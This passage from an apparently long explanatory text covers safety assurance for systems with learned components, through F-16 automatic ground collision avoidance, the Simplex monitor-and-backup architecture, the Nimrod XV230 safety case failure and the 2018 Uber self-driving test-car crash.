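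The first requirement means the system must not make a situation worse. It must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its nose is too high relative to the airflow. It also stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

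The second requirement is mostly about false alarms. One pilot told researchers during development that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. More than 600 F-16s carry the system, and it saves about one a year, so even a slightly oversensitive trigger would produce far more false alarms than rescues.

To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began when pilots had less than 1.5 seconds left to react. In the 30-degree dive, the recovery would therefore have to start between 237 and 387 metres above the ground. Errors in the terrain map, the navigation and the autopilot all have to fit within that 150-metre range. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety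 buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or switch the system off.

The order also affects the choice of manoeuvre. The F-16 system uses only one, the roll and pull, although a calculated escape route might sometimes do better. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots recognise it because they have trained to do the same.

### Twelve pilots, or perhaps thirteen

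The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after it confirmed a save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) gives 11 F-16s but quotes a figure of 15 people. The laboratory's and Lockheed Martin's current pages are undated, so their counts may differ because one page is older.

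These figures count only successes and leave out any equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The first save came in a steep strafing dive in late 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a pilot named LaCourse died in the same month. The Air Force had only just begun fitting the system, so the death is evidence against the system only if that aircraft already had it.

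The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. The saves alone are too few to confirm that figure. Twelve successes with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system works at least 78% of the time. Showing 98% at the same confidence would take about 150 successes in a row.

Skoog reports that automatic ground collision avoidance made more than 2,500 recoveries in flight tests on a research F-16 over 22 years, and that it saved the aircraft from a crash in 1995. A later test programme flew about 1,600 more recoveries in 141 flight hours. The test plan for smooth terrain began with at least four seconds of available reaction time and went no lower than 1.5 seconds, so those runs kept a margin that a real emergency may not have.

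The Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### The Simplex architecture

If a neural network flew the aircraft instead of a pilot, Auto GCAS would override it in the same way. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the general design, which he called Simplex. A primary controller, which can be as complex as needed, normally operates the vehicle. A backup controller can do little except keep the vehicle safe. A monitor checks for approaching danger, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the vehicle. Collins Aerospace's monitors around TaxiNet follow the same pattern.

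The safety argument does not rely on any assumption about the primary controller, so engineers can retrain a network without repeating the proof. This would ease the FAA's difficulty with frequent updates. The guard may also be simple enough to have no dangerous faults, a possibility Littlewood and Rushby explored. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller because they see the guard as an addition to it, not a substitute.

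The standards body ASTM International turned this into a standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269. It requires the most verification for the monitor, the backup and the switch, and it allows several backups, for example one for terrain and another for other aircraft. The 2021 edition also allows designs that adjust a command instead of replacing it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the two editions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance, and run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

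*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the idea to much larger models, with a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

A vehicle can satisfy every safety constraint and still be unable to avoid violating one moments later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that violates no constraint, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within the constraint set. The switch has to act before the vehicle leaves the safe set.

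It can do so by looking one step ahead:

1. Calculate where the vehicle would be a moment from now if it obeyed the primary controller.
2. Check whether the backup could still keep it safe from there.
3. If so, let the command through.
4. If not, use the backup immediately.

The vehicle starts in a safe state, and the switch allows only commands that lead to another safe state. So whenever the backup takes over, the previous check has already shown that recovery is possible.

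For example, suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted airspace and can speed up or brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its braking rate, which gives 50 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the primary controller commands full acceleration. In the next tenth of a second the drone would cover 2 metres and reach 20.4 metres per second, and it would then need another 52 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore allow the command only if the edge is slightly more than 54 metres away or further. At exactly 54 metres, the monitor rejects the command and the drone brakes, stopping 4 metres before the edge.

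If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 57 metres to stop and crosses the boundary, even though the monitor and the switch worked as designed. Engineers therefore have to calculate the margin from the worst braking they expect. Using 3.5 in the formula raises the threshold for the same command to about 61.5 metres. A larger margin restricts the drone somewhat on every flight, including calm ones.

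The drone's safe set has a simple formula, but an F-16's does not, so Auto GCAS simulates the recovery during flight. Simulation works for complicated vehicles, but its errors tend to grow as it predicts further ahead. It also means the backup need not be trustworthy. Even a neural network can propose escape routes if a verified monitor checks each one and the system keeps the last route that passed. If the next proposal fails the check, the vehicle follows the stored route. That route must end in a state the vehicle can maintain indefinitely, such as a safe circling pattern for an aeroplane.

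### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controller off and take over. DARPA, which ran the dogfighting programme, reported that the safety pilots never had to during the dogfights.

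Here a person guards the machine, which reverses the roles in Auto GCAS. A safety pilot can notice dangers that nobody thought to write down, but engineers cannot prove that the pilot will react in time. Dogfights in which the safety pilot never intervened are encouraging, but they do not show how the pilot would have coped with a sudden failure close to the ground or another aircraft.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes an automatic guard on the same aircraft, based on control barrier functions. Such a guard changes commands gradually instead of switching to a backup. For the drone, Hobbs and colleagues' version of the method starts from a measure of the remaining margin, h = 2ad − v², where d is the distance to the boundary. The guard limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit gets tighter as h approaches zero. If h may shrink by at most its own value per second, the highest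 acceleration the guard allows is

h/2v − a.

The drone flying at 20 metres per second may still accelerate fully with 90 metres left. At 70 metres it may no longer speed up, at 60 it has to brake at half strength, and at 50 it has to brake fully. These gradual limits avoid abrupt interventions, but they restrict the controller earlier than a switch would. They still depend on the same estimates of distance, speed and braking power.

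### Synergistic Simplex and the overcautious guard

The backup has to be simple enough to verify, and a simple backup often performs badly. In Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, a conventional program looks for obstacles in laser-scanner data while a learned system drives. Its designers can prove that the program detects any stationary obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance, and they use this guarantee to set a maximum safe speed. But the program does not account for lanes and can respond only with a full stop, so the car may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

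*Synergistic Simplex*, by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues including Sha (2026), lets the safety program and the learned system exchange information. The safety program uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, ease off the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignore the rest. When the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety program sends it that information so that the car can try to steer around the obstacle. The safety program checks the new plan and stops the car if the plan is unsafe.

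Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulation by making the learned system miss an obstacle, with ten runs for each design:

| | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Both guarded designs stopped for the obstacle in the car's own lane, so they did not finish that route. In a separate simulator, with a planner that could accept corrections, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. No test used both directions of communication together.

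Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified machine-learning outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane estimates are acceptable because the learned obstacle detector does not use them. They prove that the original guarantee still holds if only obstacle detection fails. They exclude any output that the obstacle detector depends on, since a fault in such an output could disable both the detector and the safety layer.

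If lane and obstacle detection fail together, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link to the next component. The car then has a 75% chance of behaving unsafely with no guard, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues consider this a modest drawback, because Perception Simplex never guaranteed safety in that case either.

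The size of the drawback depends on how often the two functions fail together. The paper's definition of independence does not settle that, because it requires only that neither function uses the other's output, which was also true of the 27 programs. In the test car, both functions come from one learned model with the same camera and laser scanner, so heavy rain could hide the lane markings and the parked car at once. The proof also assumes that sensors never fail and that obstacles are stationary, or at least not approaching.

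### Where an override gives no protection

Auto GCAS only protects against hitting the ground. It does not prevent an aircraft from running out of fuel or hitting another aircraft, though the Air Force has developed a separate system for avoiding other aircraft. When several protective systems are combined, their commands can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit a hill and also about to leave its permitted airspace, pulling up may take it over the boundary. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and accepts that it may break the other limit. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and is harder to verify.

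Even a perfect recovery manoeuvre can fail if the data are wrong. Auto GCAS combines satellite positioning with a stored map and does not sense the ground directly. If the map shows a ridge 100 metres too low, the error uses up two-thirds of the 150 metres available in the 30-degree dive. Integrity checks can catch a missing signal or an absurd value, but not a wrong height that is plausible. When they do find a fault, the system disengages, which prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected.

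Some situations have no safe fallback. A roll and pull needs enough speed, and below that speed Auto GCAS can only warn the pilot that it is unavailable. The designers also had to disable automatic recoveries during landing, because the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground then, and terrain height alone is not enough to tell a good approach from a bad one.

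## The Nimrod safety case: independent review that missed a fatal hazard

Engineers can build protective layers only against dangers that somebody has recognised. Much of the work behind a safety case is finding those dangers and deciding which ones need action. In 2005, a project team at Britain's Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, with help from the manufacturer and an independent adviser. A year later, a hazard listed in that safety case destroyed a Nimrod and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod contained no machine learning, but approval of a learned component will depend on the same kind of written argument and outside review.

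### A hot duct beside the fuel pipes

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had recently refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when its crew received warnings of fire and smoke. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes how they turned towards Kandahar and carried out their emergency drills. But the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode.

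Nimrod crews could shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air fed through a cross-feed duct from another engine. JPT's *Risk management* explains that this duct ran through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool, close to fuel pipes with many couplings that could leak. The duct could reach 400 degrees. The manufacturer increased the danger in about 1979 by adding a second hot duct, and again in about 1989 by fitting permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, which could make a tank overflow.

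The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that the ducts had certainly ignited the fire, and that the fuel had most likely come from an overflow during refuelling or, failing that, from a leaking coupling, according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage was indeed lost. But the source of the fuel matters little for the safety case, because a competent analysis of the bay would have had to address both possibilities.

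### Three organisations and hazard H73

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000.

BAE Systems' role was to use its engineering knowledge to find the hazards, assess them and say what to do about each one. It listed the danger of fire from the ducts as hazard H73. But Haddon-Cave found that it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* reproduces the company's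 later apology, in which it accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures.

The project team was the customer, so it should have checked this work before accepting it. Instead it put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It also failed to involve the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, very few of whom knew the safety case existed. The team then had to grade the risks that BAE Systems had left open, including H73, which it graded "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later described the official likelihood of an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and said a higher grade would have led to further action.

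The team also had a warning in November 2004, before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what the failure meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

QinetiQ should have caught these failures. Its job included checking that BAE Systems had graded the risks properly and supplied evidence that the remedies worked. It never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

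Haddon-Cave named and criticised individuals in all three organisations, but he also blamed conditions at the ministry. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he describes a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demands on the fleet. The ministry had also removed a tier of senior officers who oversaw airworthiness, and the project leader said he had felt "abandoned". A review team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

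### Independence without examination

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems and had not designed the aircraft, so it had less reason to defend the design. That is organisational independence. It makes an honest review more likely, but the review still has to take place. (QinetiQ was also less independent of the project team, which was its customer.)

A simple calculation shows what the missing examination was worth. Suppose one safety case in ten contains a serious mistake. A reviewer who works through the evidence finds 70% of such mistakes and signs only when nothing is wrong as far as they can tell. The chance that a signed case still contains a serious mistake is then

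0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%.

If the reviewer signs everything without checking it, the chance stays at 10%, no matter who employs the reviewer. It may even rise if the other parties check less because they are relying on the reviewer.

Reading the documents is not always enough either. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) makes twelve complaints about military safety cases, including that auditors examined the process and not the substance. He recalls that a former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of the Nimrod case could have confirmed that H73 had an entry, a grade and a signature without finding out whether fuel could reach the duct.

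The second leg of a British nuclear safety case is more demanding because the independent team has to examine the finished software. A second laboratory could have the same formal independence even if it saw only the supplier's summary of the fuel network.

The three organisations also shared what Haddon-Cave found to be a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Anyone who believed this had little reason to read a long report closely, so the belief was a common cause of failure in all three checks, much like the geometric mistakes that the student programmers shared.

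### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who ran the 27-version experiment with John Knight, thinks safety cases encourage this sort of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), her best-known statement of this criticism, she says that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. This is confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely her criticisms match Haddon-Cave's. He complained that military safety cases were self-fulfilling, because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. The Nimrod team spent much of its effort finding old design documents to support the answer it expected.

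Leveson (2014) would rather have regulators require specific procedures, such as a rigorous hazard analysis. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argues that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias because the developer does not choose what to tell the regulator. She also doubts that American regulators could find enough people able to judge safety arguments, or the money to pay them. She adds that some of the companies promoting safety cases in the United States hope to escape the procedures they must follow now.

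Others in the discussion were not convinced. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a railway safety case, pointed out that a developer can hold every required review and produce beautiful records of them, whether or not the reviews were any good. Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs.

The Nimrod case supports Leveson's argument only in part. Her remedy works best when a developer would otherwise omit the hazard analysis, but BAE Systems did analyse the hazards and listed the fatal one. The project team also had a safety management plan, which it failed to follow. The failure was in the judgement about H73, and somebody would still have had to make that judgement under a prescribed procedure. But she seems right about the direction of the error, since people who already believed the aircraft was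 safe rated an open, unclassified fire hazard "Tolerable".

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* gives the usual reply from regulators. Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety regime after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem. He says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much weight on challenging each safety case. He considers the Nimrod a seriously flawed example of the method and thinks Leveson relied on it too much. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on having a strong regulator. The Nimrod didn't have one, and Leveson argues that many American industries wouldn't either, because of limited resources.

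Chris Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

### Defeaters, counter-cases and remaining doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism and have tried to build the challenge into the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they keep the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence, but ask developers to search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives in the method, which are the argument for the claim (positive), the search for defeaters (negative), and the remaining doubts that somebody must accept (residual).

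A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support it. Suppose the Nimrod team had claimed that a fire in the bay was improbable because there had been none in 30 years. A rebutting defeater would be a duct at 400 degrees beside couplings that leak. An undercutting defeater would be that the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the heavy use of the fleet only from the late 1990s, so most of the 30 years provided little evidence about the aircraft as it was in 2005.

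Developers can also write a counter-case, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. Someone on the Nimrod team would have had to make the strongest case that fuel would one day reach the duct and destroy an aircraft, and the rest of the team would have had to find what was wrong with it. This gives at least one person a reason to look for hazards. It also addresses a weakness that the safety engineer Tim Kelly has described and Haddon-Cave repeats. Projects usually have someone with the skill to write a safety case but too often lack anyone with the skill to criticise it.

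For weighing evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One well-known version, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)],

where C is the claim and E the evidence. The result is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is equally likely either way.

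If an unsafe bay would cause about one fire in the fleet every hundred years, the fleet would still have about a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one (0.99³⁰), compared with 100% if the bay were safe. The 30-year record scores only 0.26 / 1.74, or about 0.15. An inspection could score much higher. If engineers looked for every route by which fuel could reach the duct, and would report finding none 95% of the time when there is no route and 10% of the time when there is one, that report would score 0.85 / 1.05, or about 0.81. A signature from someone who signs everything would score zero, because it is equally likely whether or not the bay is safe. The probabilities used for the record and the inspection are guesses, but the inspection would still score higher with quite different ones.

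The weakest part of the method is deciding which doubts to accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring would detect every new cyber attack within a day. The evidence had a defeater (a reason to doubt it), and the study assumed for the sake of the exercise that the remaining doubt was minor. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors ignore a minor doubt when they weigh the evidence, but do not say how small a doubt must be to count as minor, so practitioners have to set their own thresholds.

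H73 was already something like a defeater. It was listed as open, and the project team accepted it. Under Assurance 2.0, the team would have had to record a reason for accepting it that a reviewer could challenge, which is a real improvement. But a team that was sure the aircraft was safe could still have recorded a poor reason, and a reviewer who didn't read the case would have missed it.

### Haddon-Cave's risk cases

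Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases" because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He proposed defining a risk case as reasonable confirmation that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He recommended that the military write each case itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted each case to be succinct, easy to understand and focused on the worst hazards.

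In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December that year, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases. Britain set up an independent Military Aviation Authority in April 2010.

Haddon-Cave's proposals address a different weakness from the one Bloomfield and Rushby worked on. A mechanic who knows that the couplings leak can supply a defeater that an outside consultant would not think of. But bringing the work in-house does not by itself ensure that anyone challenges it, since the project team that graded H73 was in-house. Haddon-Cave also suggested that the regulator should own the risk case for each aircraft type, which could leave it judging its own work. This fits poorly with his principle that regulation should be independent of operations.

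The two reforms also conflict over length. Recording every defeater, answer and counter-case makes a safety case longer, but Haddon-Cave, who had seen argument diagrams several yards long, wanted far less paperwork. A short case that leads with the worst hazards and attaches the full record of challenges might satisfy both, as long as reviewers also read the record.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

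Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. But the data he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime began, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced. Leveson prefers SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an outstanding record and uses no safety cases. Wilkinson considers that a poor comparison, because one organisation runs a small number of similar submarines while many companies run very different oil platforms. In the 2014 discussion, Leveson herself called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating safety, a caution that applies to both of her examples.

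Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases reduce risk. If an industry has one every ten years on average and then introduces safety cases that halve the risk, the expected number of accidents over the next 20 years falls from two to one. But even if safety cases had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of one accident or none in that time. Technology, management and the strength of the regulator will also have changed over those 20 years.

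Researchers have therefore relied mostly on opinions. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review is useful evidence of what people in the industry believe, but such beliefs can be mistaken, as they were when the people behind the Nimrod safety case thought it was adequate.

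Later reviews have not found much more evidence for safety cases. In a cross-industry comparison, Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a regulatory tool. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little empirical evidence for the many benefits that supporters claim. They reject some objections because they rest on false premises, such as that developers always write the safety case at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also point out that one could question the evidence for any safety activity in the same way.

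Researchers could test whether safety cases improve judgement more easily than whether they prevent accidents. They could plant known faults in a design, give some assessors a safety case and others the same evidence without the argument, and count the faults each group finds.

### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA wrote that they knew of little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Supporters had usually offered an example in which the calculation produced a plausible number, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway replicated some of the work and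 showed that the techniques could also produce implausible numbers. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Averaging confidence across hazards can hide a fatal one. Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, and assessors are 99% confident that the developers have controlled each of nine but only 10% confident about the tenth, which could destroy the aircraft. The average confidence is 90%, but if the hazards are independent, the chance that all ten are under control is about 9%.

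Counting defeaters has a similar weakness. Baconian probability is written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x is the number resolved. In a case at 9|10, the unresolved defeater may be trivial or fatal. Developers can also improve the ratio by identifying and resolving easy defeaters. Ninety of these would turn 9|10 into 99|100 and leave the original defeater unresolved. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military safety cases, which gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

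*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities to weigh individual pieces of evidence but argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a whole case. A crude count can still be useful as a warning. At the 2004 handover, 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open, and anyone who had read the reports and counted them would have known that the work was unfinished. Even if BAE Systems had closed them all, somebody would still have had to check whether fuel could reach the duct.

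## The Uber test-car crash: a safeguard switched off and the safety cases that followed

The Nimrod had no automatic fire suppression where its fire broke out. Uber's self-driving test cars did have the carmaker's safeguard against hitting pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

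### A pedestrian with changing labels

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then used the object's label and earlier positions to predict its path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian:

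| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
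| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road.

Learned perception systems often mislabel things, and the NTSB accepts that a system under development will make errors. The rule about earlier positions was more harmful, because it made wrong labels lead to wrong predictions. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

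Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew about.

### The one-second pause

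The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but held off braking for one second. Uber called this pause "action suppression" and had added it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began.

After the pause, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

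The software's limit on braking, 7 metres per second squared, helps explain why it stopped trying to avoid the collision. The recorded speeds imply that the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact, when the pause began. Stopping from that speed would have taken about 27 metres at the software's limit, but about 21 metres at the harder braking that police found the car could manage on that road. The collision was therefore unavoidable under the software's limit, but at full braking the car could in theory have stopped about a metre short of her. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, though at a much lower speed.

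Auto GCAS, the F-16 system, also delays its response to avoid false alarms, but it keeps checking that a recovery is still possible and acts before it is too late. Uber's software could wait until the car no longer had time to brake.

After the crash, Uber gradually removed the pause, and its cars now brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

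### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

Volvo had equipped the car to warn the driver of a pedestrian ahead and to brake automatically if the driver did not respond. These functions worked when a person was driving but switched off when Uber's software took control. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, for two reasons:

- Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals from the other.
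- Volvo had not designed the brake module to decide which command had priority if both systems told it to brake.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

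The exact figure of 17 out of 20 deserves some caution, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the same model on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. It seems very likely that the factory system would at least have reduced the woman's injuries.

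By December 2018, Uber had moved its own radars to other frequencies and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the braking commands, so the two systems could run together. Uber had therefore switched off the protection because of problems that engineers could solve.

Aircraft designers face the same difficulty when they add a monitor or backup. Two layers can each pass their own tests and still interfere with each other through a shared radio band, power supply or control surface. If a learned landing system and a conventional backup both send commands to the same autopilot, engineers have to test them running together, including when they disagree. They also have to check when each layer switches off. Volvo's braking was off in the Tempe car, so even a sound assurance case for that braking would not have applied to the car.

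### The operator as the last layer

With Volvo's system off and Uber's software withholding braking, only the operator could prevent the crash. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. According to phone records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

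The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and operator supervision, and for a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works.

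Human supervisors are hard to rely on as a protective layer because they can become complacent. According to research the NTSB reviewed, people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. Improving the software can therefore make its human backup less reliable, so engineers who measure how well people supervise a poor version cannot assume they will supervise a better one equally well.

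Uber had also weakened this layer. Its cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A tablet had made the recording easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it.

The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. More frequent checks would probably have found more. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

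Uber later put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The system gave Uber some evidence that the driver was watching. Before, it had mostly relied on its rules.

The same questions arise for the safety pilots on the X-62A and for any crew expected to override a learned system. The assurance case has to show that the person is paying attention and that, once an error becomes noticeable, they have enough time to notice it, decide what to do and act before an accident. The 0.2 seconds after the Uber car's alert was too short for anyone to do this.

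### UL 4600 and the independent assessor

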